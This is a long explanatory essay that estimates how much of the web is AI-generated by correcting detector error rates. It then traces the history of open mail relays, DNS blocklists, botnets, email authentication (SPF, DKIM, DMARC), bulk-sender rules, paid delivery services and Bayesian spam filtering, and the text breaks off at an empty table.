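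They treated a detector as a faulty instrument whose errors they could measure and remove. Let *g* be the true share of generated pages, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *e* the share of human pages that it wrongly flags (its false positives). The share of pages it flags, *f*, is then

*f* = *g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *e*

and solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

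For pages entirely in English, their main detector, a free version of Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of human text and caught 72 percent of generated text in one benchmark. If it flagged 26 percent of a set of such pages, about 32 percent would actually be generated, because it would miss more generated pages than it would wrongly flag human ones. The researchers applied the same principle in a more elaborate statistical model, which estimated the error rates and the true share together for many groups of pages.

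The false positives came from pages crawled before 2022, when almost no text on the web was AI-generated. The rate varied widely, and on pages that mixed English with another language, the detector flagged 28.5 percent of this old text, so a raw count would have been badly wrong. To check that these were errors, the researchers ran a newer commercial version of Pangram on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

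After correction, the generated share was 23.6 percent in August 2026, and the rise had sped up. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It differed greatly from one part of the web to another:

| Kind of page, August 2026 | Generated or AI-edited |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
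| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu and .gov addresses | about 6% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |

The last two rows group sites by PageRank, a score based on how many well-linked sites link to them. The bottom 99 percent of sites hold about 70 percent of the pages and account for nearly 80 percent of the growth. Most are personal sites or belong to small businesses and local organizations, and their owners would rarely have paid a writer $200 a page.

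The researchers tried 16 other versions of their model. The August 2026 figure was between 22.3 and 24.2 percent in every version that let both the detectors' accuracy change after 2021 and the generated share change over time. The real uncertainty is wider, because all of these versions assume that accuracy changed once, around the arrival of modern chatbots, and then stayed constant. When the researchers let the false-positive rate drift from month to month in a small trial, the late rise disappeared and the final share could be anywhere from 9 to 22 percent. The data were not enough to show which assumption is right. If people's own writing has gradually come to resemble a chatbot's, a detector will flag more of it, and the result looks the same as more generated pages.

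The second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the English-language pages that Pangram had flagged in the latest snapshots. The estimate of one page in four therefore rests almost entirely on Pangram's results, after careful correction.

### Can the share level off and speed up at once?

Graphite's 50 percent and the 23.6 percent from Visokay and colleagues mostly measure different things. Graphite looked at new English articles, while the later study included pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT and that are still online.

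For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In July 2026, a detector found significant signs of AI in 10 percent of them. Among pages published after ChatGPT's launch, the figure was 35 percent. According to Pew's notes on the method, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, so the 35 percent figure describes a minority that may not be typical. The notes also cite Dolezal and colleagues (2026), who used a different archive and found the same share among new websites.

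Pew's 10 percent is far below the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues give for English-only pages, even though both teams used the same free Pangram detector. Pew did not correct for generated pages that the detector missed, and it included very short pages, on which generated text is rarer. Visokay and colleagues calculated that the detector would have flagged 13 to 19 percent if they had counted all English pages as Pew did. That range is still above Pew's figure, although they wrote that it "brackets" it. The remaining difference probably comes from how each team set up the detector. It flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from 2021 and several times that share of the other team's old pages.

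If the generated share of new articles levels off, the generated share of all pages can keep rising for years, but its growth will slow rather than speed up. Suppose a quarter of the pages in an archive are new each year, half of the new ones are generated, and 10 percent of the archive is generated at the start. After a year the share is 20 percent (three quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 50). After two years it is 27.5 percent, and after three about 33. The yearly increase falls from 10 points to 7.5 and then to about 5.6.

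If the acceleration is real, something else must have changed. Small businesses may have started using generated text later than article publishers did. Graphite counted only articles, leaving out shop pages and company home pages, and small business sites with such pages are common among the least-linked sites, where most of the growth took place. Visokay and colleagues count pages that a model has revised as well as pages it wrote, so some of the growth may come from owners running old pages through a chatbot. Publishers may also be adding pages faster than before.

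The last possibility is that the detector's errors have grown, as they did in the researchers' small trial. Pew also found an acceleration, with the share of .com pages showing signs of AI rising from 3.8 percent in the first half of 2024 to 5.5 percent a year later and 9.4 percent a year after that. But Pew used the same detector, so its figures are weaker evidence than results from a different one would be. The most likely explanation seems to be that ordinary business pages started using AI late, because growth was fastest in English and on .com addresses and slow on government and university sites, whereas a general change in how people write should appear on all of them.

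### Ninety percent by 2026

The best-known forecast was that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026. Axios traces it to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency. By the measurements above, the web in 2026 is far below that. The highest figure, Graphite's, is about 50 percent, and it covers only new articles in English.

*Dream machine* (2026) repeats a version of the forecast in which 90 to 99 percent of online content will be "AI-generated or AI-assisted" by 2030. That is four years later than the earlier date, and including AI-assisted content makes the claim much easier to satisfy. If the share of generated and edited pages kept climbing by 8.1 points a year, it would reach about 59 percent at the end of 2030. Even that would require well over half of new pages to be generated, because generated pages can't make up a larger share of an archive than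 of the pages added to it, unless people delete human pages faster than generated ones.

"Online content" might also mean something other than web pages. Visokay and colleagues could not measure social media posts, short comments or anything behind a login, and detectors are unreliable on very short texts. Counting pictures, videos and automated posts could push the total well above a quarter, or below it, but nobody has a good way to count them all. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* adds that many articles now mix human and AI work, since a person may use a model to outline, draft or edit. If one corrected sentence makes a text "AI-assisted", 90 percent by 2030 is quite believable, but we would learn very little from it about who is writing the web.

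## How open relays were closed and spammers moved to botnets

The speed of a telephone modem limited how much mail a spammer could send in a day. Sending a 10-kilobyte advertisement directly to 1,000 people, each at a different provider, meant transmitting the text 1,000 times. That was about 10 megabytes, which took three quarters of an hour at 28.8 kilobits per second. With an open relay, the spammer could upload the text once with the 1,000 addresses in about 11 seconds, and the relay's owner paid to send the copies.

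According to *The return of the open relays* (2013) by Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, a company called Cyber Promotions was the first to spam internet users on a massive scale, around 1997. It used its own servers until administrators around the world blocked them, then began relaying mail through other companies' servers without permission. It sent many thousands of messages through each one, often overloading the server's connection so that its owner could neither send nor receive mail. It also changed relays constantly, so blocking the previous one did little good.

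Lindberg called this theft of service and thought it illegal in most countries, but the owner of a relay in Sweden would find it extremely difficult to collect damages if the spammer and the recipients were in the United States. He recommended closing the relays by configuring each server to accept a message only if the recipient is one of its own users or the server recognizes the connecting machine as authorized.

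Closing a relay was a nuisance, though. Travelling employees could no longer send mail through the office server from someone else's network, and some mail software needed an unofficial patch. If no spammer had found the server yet, its administrator gained nothing by closing it, and the benefit went to strangers who would receive less spam.

### How a blocklist works

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. Vixie had wanted to keep Cyber Promotions off his own systems, and many people followed his lead, according to *Barbed Wire on the Electronic Frontier*, the Berkman Center's notes from a 1999 Harvard class where he spoke. A shared list of addresses whose mail subscribers refuse is called a blocklist.

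Rand and Vixie first distributed theirs as a feed for routers, the machines that direct internet traffic, which cut off all traffic from a listed address. Many network managers wanted to block only the mail. The two therefore turned to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses and which mail servers already used. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, gives an example that works like this:

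1. A machine with the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a mail server.
2. The server reverses the four numbers and adds the name of the blocklist, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It asks the DNS for the address of that name, as it would for a website.
4. If the name doesn't exist, the machine is not on the list and the server carries on. If the answer is 127.0.0.2, a dummy value that leads nowhere, the machine is on the list. The server refuses the mail, often with an error message that gives the reason.

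The server has to reverse the numbers because the general part comes last in a DNS name but first in a numerical address. Vixie (1998), *RBL Update*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, describes a customer who forgot to do this when looking up a provider's mail server, whose address ended in 2. The lookup therefore checked an address beginning with 2, and the list blocked all of those at the time because none had yet been assigned. The customer decided that the provider was a spammer and cancelled a leased data line.

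A mail server usually checks a machine's IP address against a blocklist as soon as the machine connects, so it doesn't have to store or read the message. The server refuses every message from a listed address, however much the wording varies, so language models don't help spammers get past a blocklist.

### Closing relays without a law

The list became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), and its founders set up the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) to run it. It worked well against spammers who sent from their own fixed addresses. This pushed them towards other people's servers, according to Lewis and Sergeant's *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (2012). Post's law review article *Of Black Holes and Decentralized Law Making in Cyberspace* notes that MAPS also listed networks that allowed open relaying. *So What's MAPS Really All About*, in the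 trade publication Chief Marketer, estimated that 40 percent of internet users were on systems that used the list.

In June 1998 Vixie listed the mail servers of MSN, Microsoft's internet service, because spammers were relaying through them. MSN moved its relays to new addresses. Its support staff told customers that only the other side could lift the block, but customers kept calling to ask why their mail was bouncing. After three and a half days Microsoft called MAPS and, as Vixie reported it, said "ok, we give up" and promised to close its relays.

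No court or regulator was involved, and running an open relay was still legal in 2003, when American agencies and officials from Australia, Canada and Japan wrote to the operators of over 1,000 relays about the problems the relays caused. *News Article* (Shafranovich, 2003), a post to an anti-spam mailing list, quotes a press report in which a lawyer for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said it was legal. But when administrators left a relay open, other people's servers refused their organization's mail, and their colleagues wanted it fixed. The blocklist thus shifted onto relay owners some of the trouble their relays had caused everyone else.

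The Harvard class argued about whether anyone should have this power. David Post, who wrote the law review article, defended the list as a form of shunning. Administrators joined voluntarily, and he preferred this to a law that would have to define spam and could put people in jail. MIT's network manager replied that providers chose the list and imposed it on customers, who might have access to only one broadband company. Vixie admitted that it sounded pretty bad when he looked at it objectively, because one person could block a large part of the network without any accountability. He thought it was necessary because some providers wouldn't shut down spammers' accounts.

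The MSN case supports both sides. Microsoft closed its relays only because its customers suffered, and most of those customers had never heard of an open relay.

### Relays that had never sent spam

MAPS usually gave an administrator a chance to fix a relay before listing it. Other lists added relays faster, and their operators disagreed about how much proof they needed to list one.

In May 1999 Al Iverson announced a list of relays that spammers had used, and he kept a sample of the spam from each one as proof. After a few days the list had 123 relays, and about 10 administrators had written to say they had fixed their servers. He refused to list a huge provider such as Earthlink unless it had ignored complaints for months. MAPS later took over his list and called it the Relay Spam Stopper (RSS).

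Alan Brown, who ran an internet company in New Zealand, took the opposite approach with his Open Relay Behavior-modification System (ORBS). His software searched the internet for servers that would forward a stranger's mail. According to Salon's *A spam cop goes AWOL* (2001), he listed these servers at once, even if no spammer had ever used them. He also listed servers that blocked his tests.

There was a good argument for this. Spammers changed relays constantly, so a list that added relays only after they had sent spam would always be one spam run behind. But the tests annoyed people who had done nothing wrong. John Oliver, an administrator in San Diego whose server was not an open relay, told Salon that ORBS repeatedly tested it for 45 minutes at a time. Critics said that Brown was using other people's machines without their consent, which was what he objected to spammers doing. In 1999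 MAPS put ORBS on its blocklist for three months, and ORBS listed MAPS in return.

Brown lost sympathy mainly because his list came to include people he had quarrelled with. He said six mail servers at Xtra, New Zealand's largest internet provider, were open relays, and Foreman reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that Brown then extended the block to all the company's addresses. Xtra said the listing had nothing to do with relays or spam. In May 2001 Xtra and another provider, Actrix, won a court injunction. Computerworld New Zealand's *Court order gets Xtra Actrix off spam list* quotes Brown's policy: "if you threaten ORBS you'll be manually listed." He told the paper he had to comply, but he also sent the companies' addresses to his largest customers so they could block them by hand.

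ORBS went offline within days. By July, volunteers in Arizona, England and Denmark had each started a new list using the roughly 94,000 relays ORBS had listed, according to HITB's *Spam Blockers Pass It On* (2001). The Danish list was the Open Relay Database (ORDB).

Iverson's caution eventually became accepted practice. Lewis and Sergeant's guidelines for blocklists forbid testing a server without a specific reason to suspect it. They also say that an operator who claims to list only open relays must not list anything else, and must not charge for removal, which would come close to a protection racket.

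### The remaining one percent

Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, measured how quickly open relays were closed. He drew random samples of 500 mail servers from the addresses on the mailing lists of the Internet Mail Consortium, the trade association he worked for. His program, acting as an outside sender, tried to send a message through each server to a test address. He counted a server as an open relay only if the message arrived.

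| Date | Open relays among 500 servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 259 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 182 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 88 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 32 | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 2 | 0.4% |

People on the mailing lists of an email trade association probably maintained their servers better than most, so the true shares may have been higher. But LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out* reports a similar fall among British companies, from 91 percent of the servers that a security firm tested in 1997 to 1 percent in a later survey. Blocklists explain only part of the fall, because over the same years the developers of mail software changed its default settings so that newly installed servers would refuse to relay for strangers.

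Around 2001, some anti-spam activists predicted that closing open relays would reduce spam by 90 percent, according to the legal news service Out-Law, because spammers would have to use more expensive and more traceable routes. Lindberg had been more pessimistic in 1999. He warned that even if 99 percent of servers closed their relays at once, "spammers would still find the remaining 1% and use them", or would connect directly to each recipient's server at a higher cost.

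Lindberg was right. Hoffman noted that spam had increased significantly while the last relays in his samples were closing, and concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. That goes too far, because his survey measured the share of servers that were open, not their number. Spammers could keep using relays as long as enough of them stayed open, however small their share. Spamhaus puts the number of active relays at 200,000 to 250,000 in 2002. If each forwarded only 10,000 messages a day, together they could still carry at least 2 billion a day.

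### Hijacked home computers

During 2003 spammers moved from open relays to botnets. The volunteers who ran the Open Relay Database closed it in December 2006, when it still listed about 225,000 relays. John Levine, who later wrote the description of DNS blocklists, told Redmond Channel Partner that virus-controlled computers now sent the vast majority of spam, and that there were far more of them than there had ever been open relays (*Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve*).

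A botnet sends spam directly from each hijacked computer to the recipients' servers. This is the expensive route that Lindberg described, but it uses the owners' computers and connections instead of the spammer's. It is also hard to block, because many home connections get a new address every day or every time they reconnect. MSN's support staff had told the blocked customer in 1998 that each log-on brought a new address. By the time a hijacked computer's address is on a blocklist, the computer may have a different one, and the next customer to get the old address is blocked. Levine writes that a list of addresses seen sending spam might change every few minutes.

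Some blocklists therefore cover all the addresses that internet providers assign to home users, including those that have never sent spam. Few home users need to deliver mail directly to a recipient's server, since their mail program sends it through their provider or mail service.

Providers can stop such mail before it leaves their network. Mail servers receive messages from each other through a numbered channel called port 25, and many providers now block home customers from connecting to port 25 on outside servers. A hijacked computer then has to send its spam through the provider's own server, where the provider can notice that a customer has suddenly sent 50,000 messages. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued against banning open relays partly because it might lead providers to impose other restrictions. Providers did impose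 more restrictions, and people who want to run a mail server at home often can't.

The hijacked computers in a botnet need someone to tell them what to send, a weakness that scattered relays didn't have. In March 2011 Microsoft got a court order against the unknown operators of Rustock, a botnet of about a million computers that mostly advertised pills. With help from US marshals, Microsoft seized the command servers from several American hosting companies. The computers were still infected but received no more orders, and spam worldwide fell by about a third. Spam volumes also change for other reasons, but such a large and sudden drop would be hard to explain without the takedown.

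### What a sending address is worth

Blocklists forced spammers to keep finding new addresses to send from. If a new address costs *a* and sends *n* messages before it is blocked, blocking adds *a* / *n* to the cost of each message. Storm's pharmacy spam earned $3.93 per million messages. At that rate, an address that sends 10,000 messages earns about 4 cents, and one that sends only 1,000 earns about 0.4 cents. A spammer who pays more than that for the address loses money. Faster blocklists therefore drive out spammers who pay for their addresses, but not those who can hijack computers by the thousand.

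An address that receiving servers already trust is worth much more to a spammer. Spamhaus found open relays coming back in 2012 and 2013. Spammers were abusing at least 10 to 20 new ones every day, because spam from a real company's mail server often got past filters. Most of these relays were open by accident. A company would put a security device in front of its mail server to screen incoming messages, and the server would treat everything the device passed on as coming from inside the company. If the device didn't refuse mail addressed to outsiders, the server forwarded it. Spammers found most of these mistakes within days, if not hours.

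Blocking harms honest small senders more than spammers. A spammer with a million hijacked computers loses little when a list blocks a thousand of them, but a small firm with one mail server loses much of its outgoing mail if a list blocks that server's address. The firm may have done nothing wrong, since some lists block a whole range of addresses because of spam from a few of them. Lewis and Sergeant accept such "collateral damage" as long as list operators disclose their policy, because no filter is perfect.

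Large senders can often get an exception. When ORBS blocked MIT, some companies that used the list added a rule to let MIT's mail through, which someone in the Harvard class called "Justice for the Mighty". A bakery with a newsletter can't expect the same treatment and may find it easier to pay a company with trusted addresses to send its mail.

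## How delivering email became a paid service

A company with trusted addresses can charge for sending a bakery's newsletter because mail providers judge senders by their past. For years, providers could judge only the numerical address of the machine that connected to them, since a stranger could fake everything else about a message. But a sender that moves to a new server gets a new address, so a legitimate firm loses its good record and a spammer escapes a bad one. Judging the name in the "From:" line works better only if a provider can tell whether the name is real.

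### One forged message

Suppose a forger wants Jones to think that a message comes from Jones's bank, which owns the domain bank.example (the part of its email addresses after the @ sign). The forger rents a machine, connects to Jones's mail server, and can type a false address both after the MAIL command, where Jones will never see it, and in the "From:" line. Jones's server can now run three checks, all of which use DNS records that only a domain's owner can publish under its name.

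The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks the address given in the MAIL command. The bank publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail, and Jones's server looks for the connecting machine on that list. If the forger gave the bank's address, the check fails. But the forger can instead give an address at their own domain, forger.example, and publish a list that includes the rented machine. SPF then passes, and Jones still sees the bank's name in the "From:" line.

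DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature, which the bank's server computes from the message and a secret key. The bank publishes a matching public key in the DNS, and Jones's server uses it to check that the bank's server signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. The forger doesn't have the bank's key but can still add a valid signature for forger.example.

DMARC, which stands for Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance, connects these results to the name that Jones sees. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, a message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for the same domain that appears in the "From:" line. The forged message fails however the forger goes about it:

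| Check | Forger types the bank's address after MAIL | Forger uses forger.example after MAIL and signs as forger.example |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Fails | Passes for forger.example |
| DKIM | No valid signature | Passes for forger.example |
| DMARC | Fails | Fails, because "From:" shows bank.example |

In its DMARC record, the bank can also ask receiving providers to do nothing special with messages that fail, put them in the spam folder, or refuse them. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) examined the DNS records of the million most popular domains and found 458,467 with a DMARC record. Only 46.9 percent of these requested that all failing mail be put in the spam folder or refused. The most common record, which 58,064 domains had copied character for character, requests no action.

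Some of this is neglect, but some is caution. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, commented on the article that he already had trouble getting mail into Gmail and feared that a stricter policy would make it worse. Strict policies also block some legitimate mail, such as messages that a mailing list passes on from its own server.

### What a proven name is good for

The forger can get past all three checks by registering bank-alerts.example, publishing the right records and emailing Jones from that domain. Passing the message is correct, because it does come from the domain's owner. Spammers can therefore prove their identity as easily as legitimate businesses can.

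But a mail provider can now record what recipients do with mail from each authenticated domain. Sender reputation is the score a provider gives a sending address or domain based on its past behaviour. A domain keeps its reputation when its owner changes servers, so a good reputation is worth protecting.

This only works if new domains start with little trust, since one can cost under a dollar. Google limits how much mail a domain can deliver to Gmail in a given time and advises new senders to start small and build up slowly. Gmail may slow down mail from a sender who suddenly doubles their volume. At the $3.93 per million messages that Storm's pharmacy spam earned, a one-dollar domain has to send about 250,000 messages to pay for itself, which takes seven weeks at 5,000 a day. Spam that reached more inboxes would earn the dollar back faster but also draw complaints sooner.

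### Five thousand messages a day

In February 2024 Google began requiring everyone who sends email to personal Gmail accounts to authenticate it. Small senders need SPF or DKIM. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day needs both, plus a DMARC record and a "From:" address whose domain matches the SPF or DKIM domain. Mail from subdomains counts toward the 5,000, so 2,500 messages from shop.example and 2,500 from offers.shop.example reach the threshold. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches it once is permanently classified as a bulk sender.

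Google also tells senders to keep the share of recipients who mark their mail as spam below 0.1 percent and never to let it reach 0.3 percent. For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, those limits are five and fifteen complaints. Each click on "Report spam" makes the sender's future mail slightly less likely to arrive, so the sender bears a small part of the externality.

Marketing messages must also offer one-click unsubscribing. The sender adds two hidden lines to the message, which let Gmail show its own unsubscribe button and pass the request to the sender, so the reader doesn't have to search a website. The button also helps the sender, because people who can't easily leave a list tend to report it as spam. Receipts, password resets and other automatic messages triggered by a person's own action, known as transactional email, don't need the button.

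For almost two years Google enforced these rules patchily. In November 2025 it announced that mail that broke them would meet delays and outright rejection, and Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025), a blog post for people who send bulk email, noted that the requirements themselves had not changed. The penalties depend on the rule:

| Failure by a bulk sender | What Google does |
|---|---|
| No SPF or no DKIM, or a "From:" line that doesn't match | Delays or rejects the message, or puts it in the spam folder |
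| Unencrypted connection or faulty DNS records for the server | The same |
| More than 0.3 percent complaints | Refuses to help with delivery problems |
| No one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail | The same |

So Google rejects mail mainly when it can't tell who sent it. If a sender has proven its identity but its mail is unpopular, Google gradually sends more of that mail to spam folders. The penalty for a missing DMARC record falls somewhere between the two. Google's table lists only the loss of help, but its list of error messages includes one for slowing down such mail.

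Microsoft followed in 2025. *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, announced rules on 2 April for mail to Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses. They also apply from 5,000 messages a day and require SPF, DKIM and DMARC. At the end of April Microsoft decided to reject failing messages instead of putting them in the junk folder. Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails* quotes its explanation that neither sender nor recipient could tell why messages had landed there. The rejections began on 5 May, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025), though Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step.

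Someone with 100 domains could send 1,000 messages a day to Gmail from each without ever counting as a bulk sender. Spam written by hand would have looked much the same from all 100, making the connection easier to spot. A cheap language model can word every message differently for about 0.015 cents each. But the complaint limit still applies to each domain, and at 1,000 messages a day, three complaints are enough to reach it.

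### What a delivery service sells

A business can't simply send its newsletter from the office mailbox. Microsoft does not support sending bulk email with Microsoft 365, its office software. Most firms therefore pay a delivery service to send their bulk email from servers with a good sender reputation.

Small customers of an email delivery service usually share an IP address. Gmail judges a shared address by the behaviour of everyone who uses it, so each customer's delivery depends on how the others behave. If the customers together exceed the address's limit, Gmail stops accepting mail from any of them. The service therefore has a strong reason to remove spammers quickly. Google also holds the service responsible for what its clients send and tells it to immediately remove any client who sends spam.

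Larger customers can rent their own IP address. Postmark, a delivery service, offers this only to customers who send at least 300,000 emails a month, presumably because an address that sends little mail can't build up much of a record. *Amazon SES pricing*, the price list for Amazon's Simple Email Service, includes addresses that Amazon "warms up" automatically, gradually raising the volume until mail providers trust them. Twilio, which owns the delivery service SendGrid, sells automatic warm-up too. It also passes on complaints that mail providers report and manages a list of people the customer should not email again.

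Postmark keeps marketing and transactional mail on separate sending systems. If they shared one, complaints about a shop's special offers could stop its customers from getting their password resets.

Personal contacts used to matter more for getting email delivered. *The Death of Decentralized Email* draws on an engineer's decade at Bronto Software, an email marketing company whose output grew from a few hundred thousand messages a day to over 100 million. Bronto ended up hiring full-time "deliverability specialists", who were not engineers, to stay on good terms with internet providers and the people who ran blocklists. Google now says it doesn't accept requests from delivery services to let their mail through.

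### Does the price keep spammers out?

Amazon's simplest pricing is 10 cents per 1,000 emails, though new accounts start on a plan that charges 16 cents. Postmark costs several times as much as Amazon, and SendGrid's paid plans begin at $19.95 a month, or $89.95 with a separate address. The table gives prices for Postmark's cheapest paid plan at two volumes, and spam prices from around 2011.

| Way of sending | Cost per million messages |
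|---|---|
| Spam from a rented botnet | $33 |
| Spam sent by a paid spammer | $100 to $500 |
| Amazon SES, pay as you go | $100 |
| Amazon SES, starting plan | $160 |
| Postmark, 1.5 million a month | $517 |
| Postmark, 10,000 a month | $1,500 |

The bakery now pays about what a pill seller once paid a spammer. Some estimates of the spam price are lower, such as the $60 in MIT lecture notes on the economics of spam, but Amazon charges less than twice even that. To write to 2,000 subscribers every week, the bakery would pay about $1.40 a month to Amazon or $15 to Postmark.

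Amazon's price of $100 per million messages is about 25 times what Storm earned per million, but it might not deter a spammer whose messages reached inboxes. Storm earned so little because most of its messages never did, and getting messages into inboxes is the purpose of a delivery service. At about $50 per sale, a spammer needs two sales per million messages to cover Amazon's price. Storm made 28 sales from the 82.7 million messages that mail servers accepted. If all 28 buyers found the message in their inbox, and fewer than 14 million of the accepted messages got that far, Storm made more than two sales per million inbox messages. A spammer who could pay Amazon's price to reach only inboxes would then have made money. The true number may well have been below 14 million, since hardly any of the researchers' own test messages got into Gmail inboxes, although many small mail systems filtered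 badly.

The service stops spammers by refusing to keep sending their messages. The cost of a blocked address, *a* / *n*, applies to domain names and accounts too. Suppose it takes $200 in fees and time to build up a domain that mail providers trust. A firm that sends 100,000 emails a month for five years spreads this over 6 million messages, which adds $33 per million. A spammer pays Amazon the same rate, but if the service cuts them off after 50,000 messages, the same $200 adds $4,000 per million, and they need a new domain and account to continue.

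The fee mostly covers servers, warm-up and staff who deal with complaints. None of it goes to readers or their mail providers, whereas providers received a share under the paid certification scheme that Goodmail ran in the 2000s. The price may still discourage careless senders a little, since sending a newsletter to 100,000 people who never open it costs $10 at Amazon. But that is only a hundredth of a cent per message, far less than the 3.5 cents of a reader's time that Rao and Reiley attached to each unwanted message.

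### Where the mail goes

Fewer organizations now receive their own mail, too. A domain's MX record in DNS names the server that accepts its mail. Berezin found that 44.6 percent of the popular domains with an MX record ran their own mail server in 2016, and 22.4 percent did on 18 July 2026. Google received mail for 21.8 percent and Microsoft for 16.8 percent. The next largest provider he could name, the security company Proofpoint, had 1.9 percent.

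The first figure comes from a different list of popular sites, so the fall may not be exactly 22 points. Counting by MX records also overstates how many domains run their own mail servers. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, give the example of gsipartners.com, whose record names mailhost.gsipartners.com, a server that belongs to Google. Using the records alone, they identified the right provider for only 40 percent of one sample of .com domains. When they also checked how each server identified itself when contacted, they got at least 97 percent right in every sample. With this method, they still found that a handful of providers grew between 2017 and 2021 while in-house mail shrank. The true share of domains with their own server is therefore probably below 22.4 percent, and there is little doubt that it has fallen.

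These are shares of domains, not of people. Everyone with a personal Gmail address uses the same domain, so mailboxes must be much more concentrated than domains. *The Death of Decentralized Email* states that five companies serve over 90 percent of users but gives no source.

### "The oligopoly has won"

Carlos Fenollosa ran his own mail server from 1999 until September 2022, when he handed his mail to one of the large providers. *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) reports that he had SPF, DKIM and DMARC in place, had registered with Google's and Microsoft's tools for senders, and had sent no spam from his address in ten years, but his mail still disappeared. He blames the large providers for blocking whole ranges of addresses and deleting messages without telling anyone, which he says forces people to pay for an industry-approved delivery service. He calls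 this a racket, although he concedes in a footnote that his "little conspiracy theory" is surely exaggerated.

APNIC's *Email is getting harder to self-host. Or is it?* (2024), a blog post from the organization that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, summarizes the other side, which is that setting up the three records isn't hard and free software exists for every part of the job. Some administrators blame delivery problems on a lack of skill, but the post suggests that the real cause may be spam from neighbours in the same range of addresses. It also suggests that people whose mail is blocked for this reason have no clear way to find out why or to appeal.

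Russ Watson, a reader in that position, commented that his firm's address was clean, but that a list had blocked the whole range of 8,192 addresses it belonged to at his New Zealand provider. Kamath still runs his family's servers, though his mail to Google usually goes to spam. Berezin told him that Microsoft keeps a private blocklist and does remove small senders who fill in a form, though they sometimes get no answer or a canned reply. People who still run their own servers mostly confirm Fenollosa's facts, and the disagreement is over motive.

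Large providers can treat small servers badly without planning to. If Gmail wrongly blocks Fenollosa, a few of his friends miss a message and most of them never know, whereas letting a spammer through exposes thousands of users to spam. Blocking the whole range of addresses therefore does Google less harm, even though Fenollosa's messages go undelivered. *The Death of Decentralized Email* likewise describes many small engineering decisions over many years, not a conspiracy.

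Fenollosa's remedies seem reasonable on this view. He proposes that a first ban last ten minutes and later ones a day, a week and a month, so that an address can recover after a spammer leaves it. He also wants a daily notice of deleted mail and an end to blocking whole ranges of addresses, and he would gladly pay a fee to prove that he is honest. Such a fee could work, as the cost of an identity does, because he would pay once and a spammer would have to pay again after every ban.

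### How much of the shift did spam cause?

Spam gave large email providers an advantage. A firm that runs its own server has to keep its filter up to date against spam from the whole world, which takes about as much work for ten mailboxes as for ten thousand. Reiley and Rao argue that economies of scale in spam prevention helped to concentrate email among a few companies, and Gans argues on Digitopoly that good filters won the large providers customers.

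But a firm that moves to Google or Microsoft also gets calendars, shared documents and someone else to maintain the server, and might have moved for those alone. Berezin points out that DNS hosting and the networks that deliver web pages have become concentrated too, though neither involves spam filtering. His 22.4 percent also doesn't address Fenollosa's complaint, which is about sending, because MX records show only who receives a domain's mail. A firm that receives mail on its own server and pays Amazon to send its newsletters would still look independent in the MX data. Spam is probably the main reason firms pay for sending, since a delivery service sells little else that they couldn't do themselves, but it looks like only one of several reasons they pay for receiving.

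If the bulk-sender rules of 2024 pushed people off their own servers, the decline should have sped up afterwards. It averaged about 2.2 points a year over ten years, and it was half a point in the thirty days before Berezin's snapshot, a rate of six points a year. One month is too short to tell a new trend from noise.

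## How email spam filters work and who pays for them

A firm that uses Google or Microsoft for email also gets a spam filter. Blocklists and sender reputation let the provider reject much of the spam based on who sent it. The rest comes from senders with no record or a good one, so the filter has to rely on the content of the message.

Early filters used rules that people wrote by hand. Graham (2002), a programmer, reports in his essay *A Plan for Spam* that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of his spam and 1.2 percent of his wanted mail. He spent six months adding rules, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to recognize, and stricter rules caught more wanted mail. He then tried a program that counted words, which worked much better. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) had already tested the same idea at Stanford and Microsoft in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering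 Junk E-Mail*. Both methods use Bayes' rule, a formula for combining pieces of evidence into one probability.

### A filter worked by hand

Graham began with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones that he had already sorted. For each word, his program counted the appearances in spam (*b*) and in wanted mail (*g*). With two piles of equal size, the probability that a message containing the word is spam comes to

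*P* = *b* / (*b* + 2*g*)

Graham doubled each word's count in wanted mail so that the filter would lean towards delivering a message. He also ignored rare words and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word could decide whether a message was spam. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Word | Times in 4,000 spam messages | Times in 4,000 wanted messages | Probability of spam |
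|---|---|---|---|
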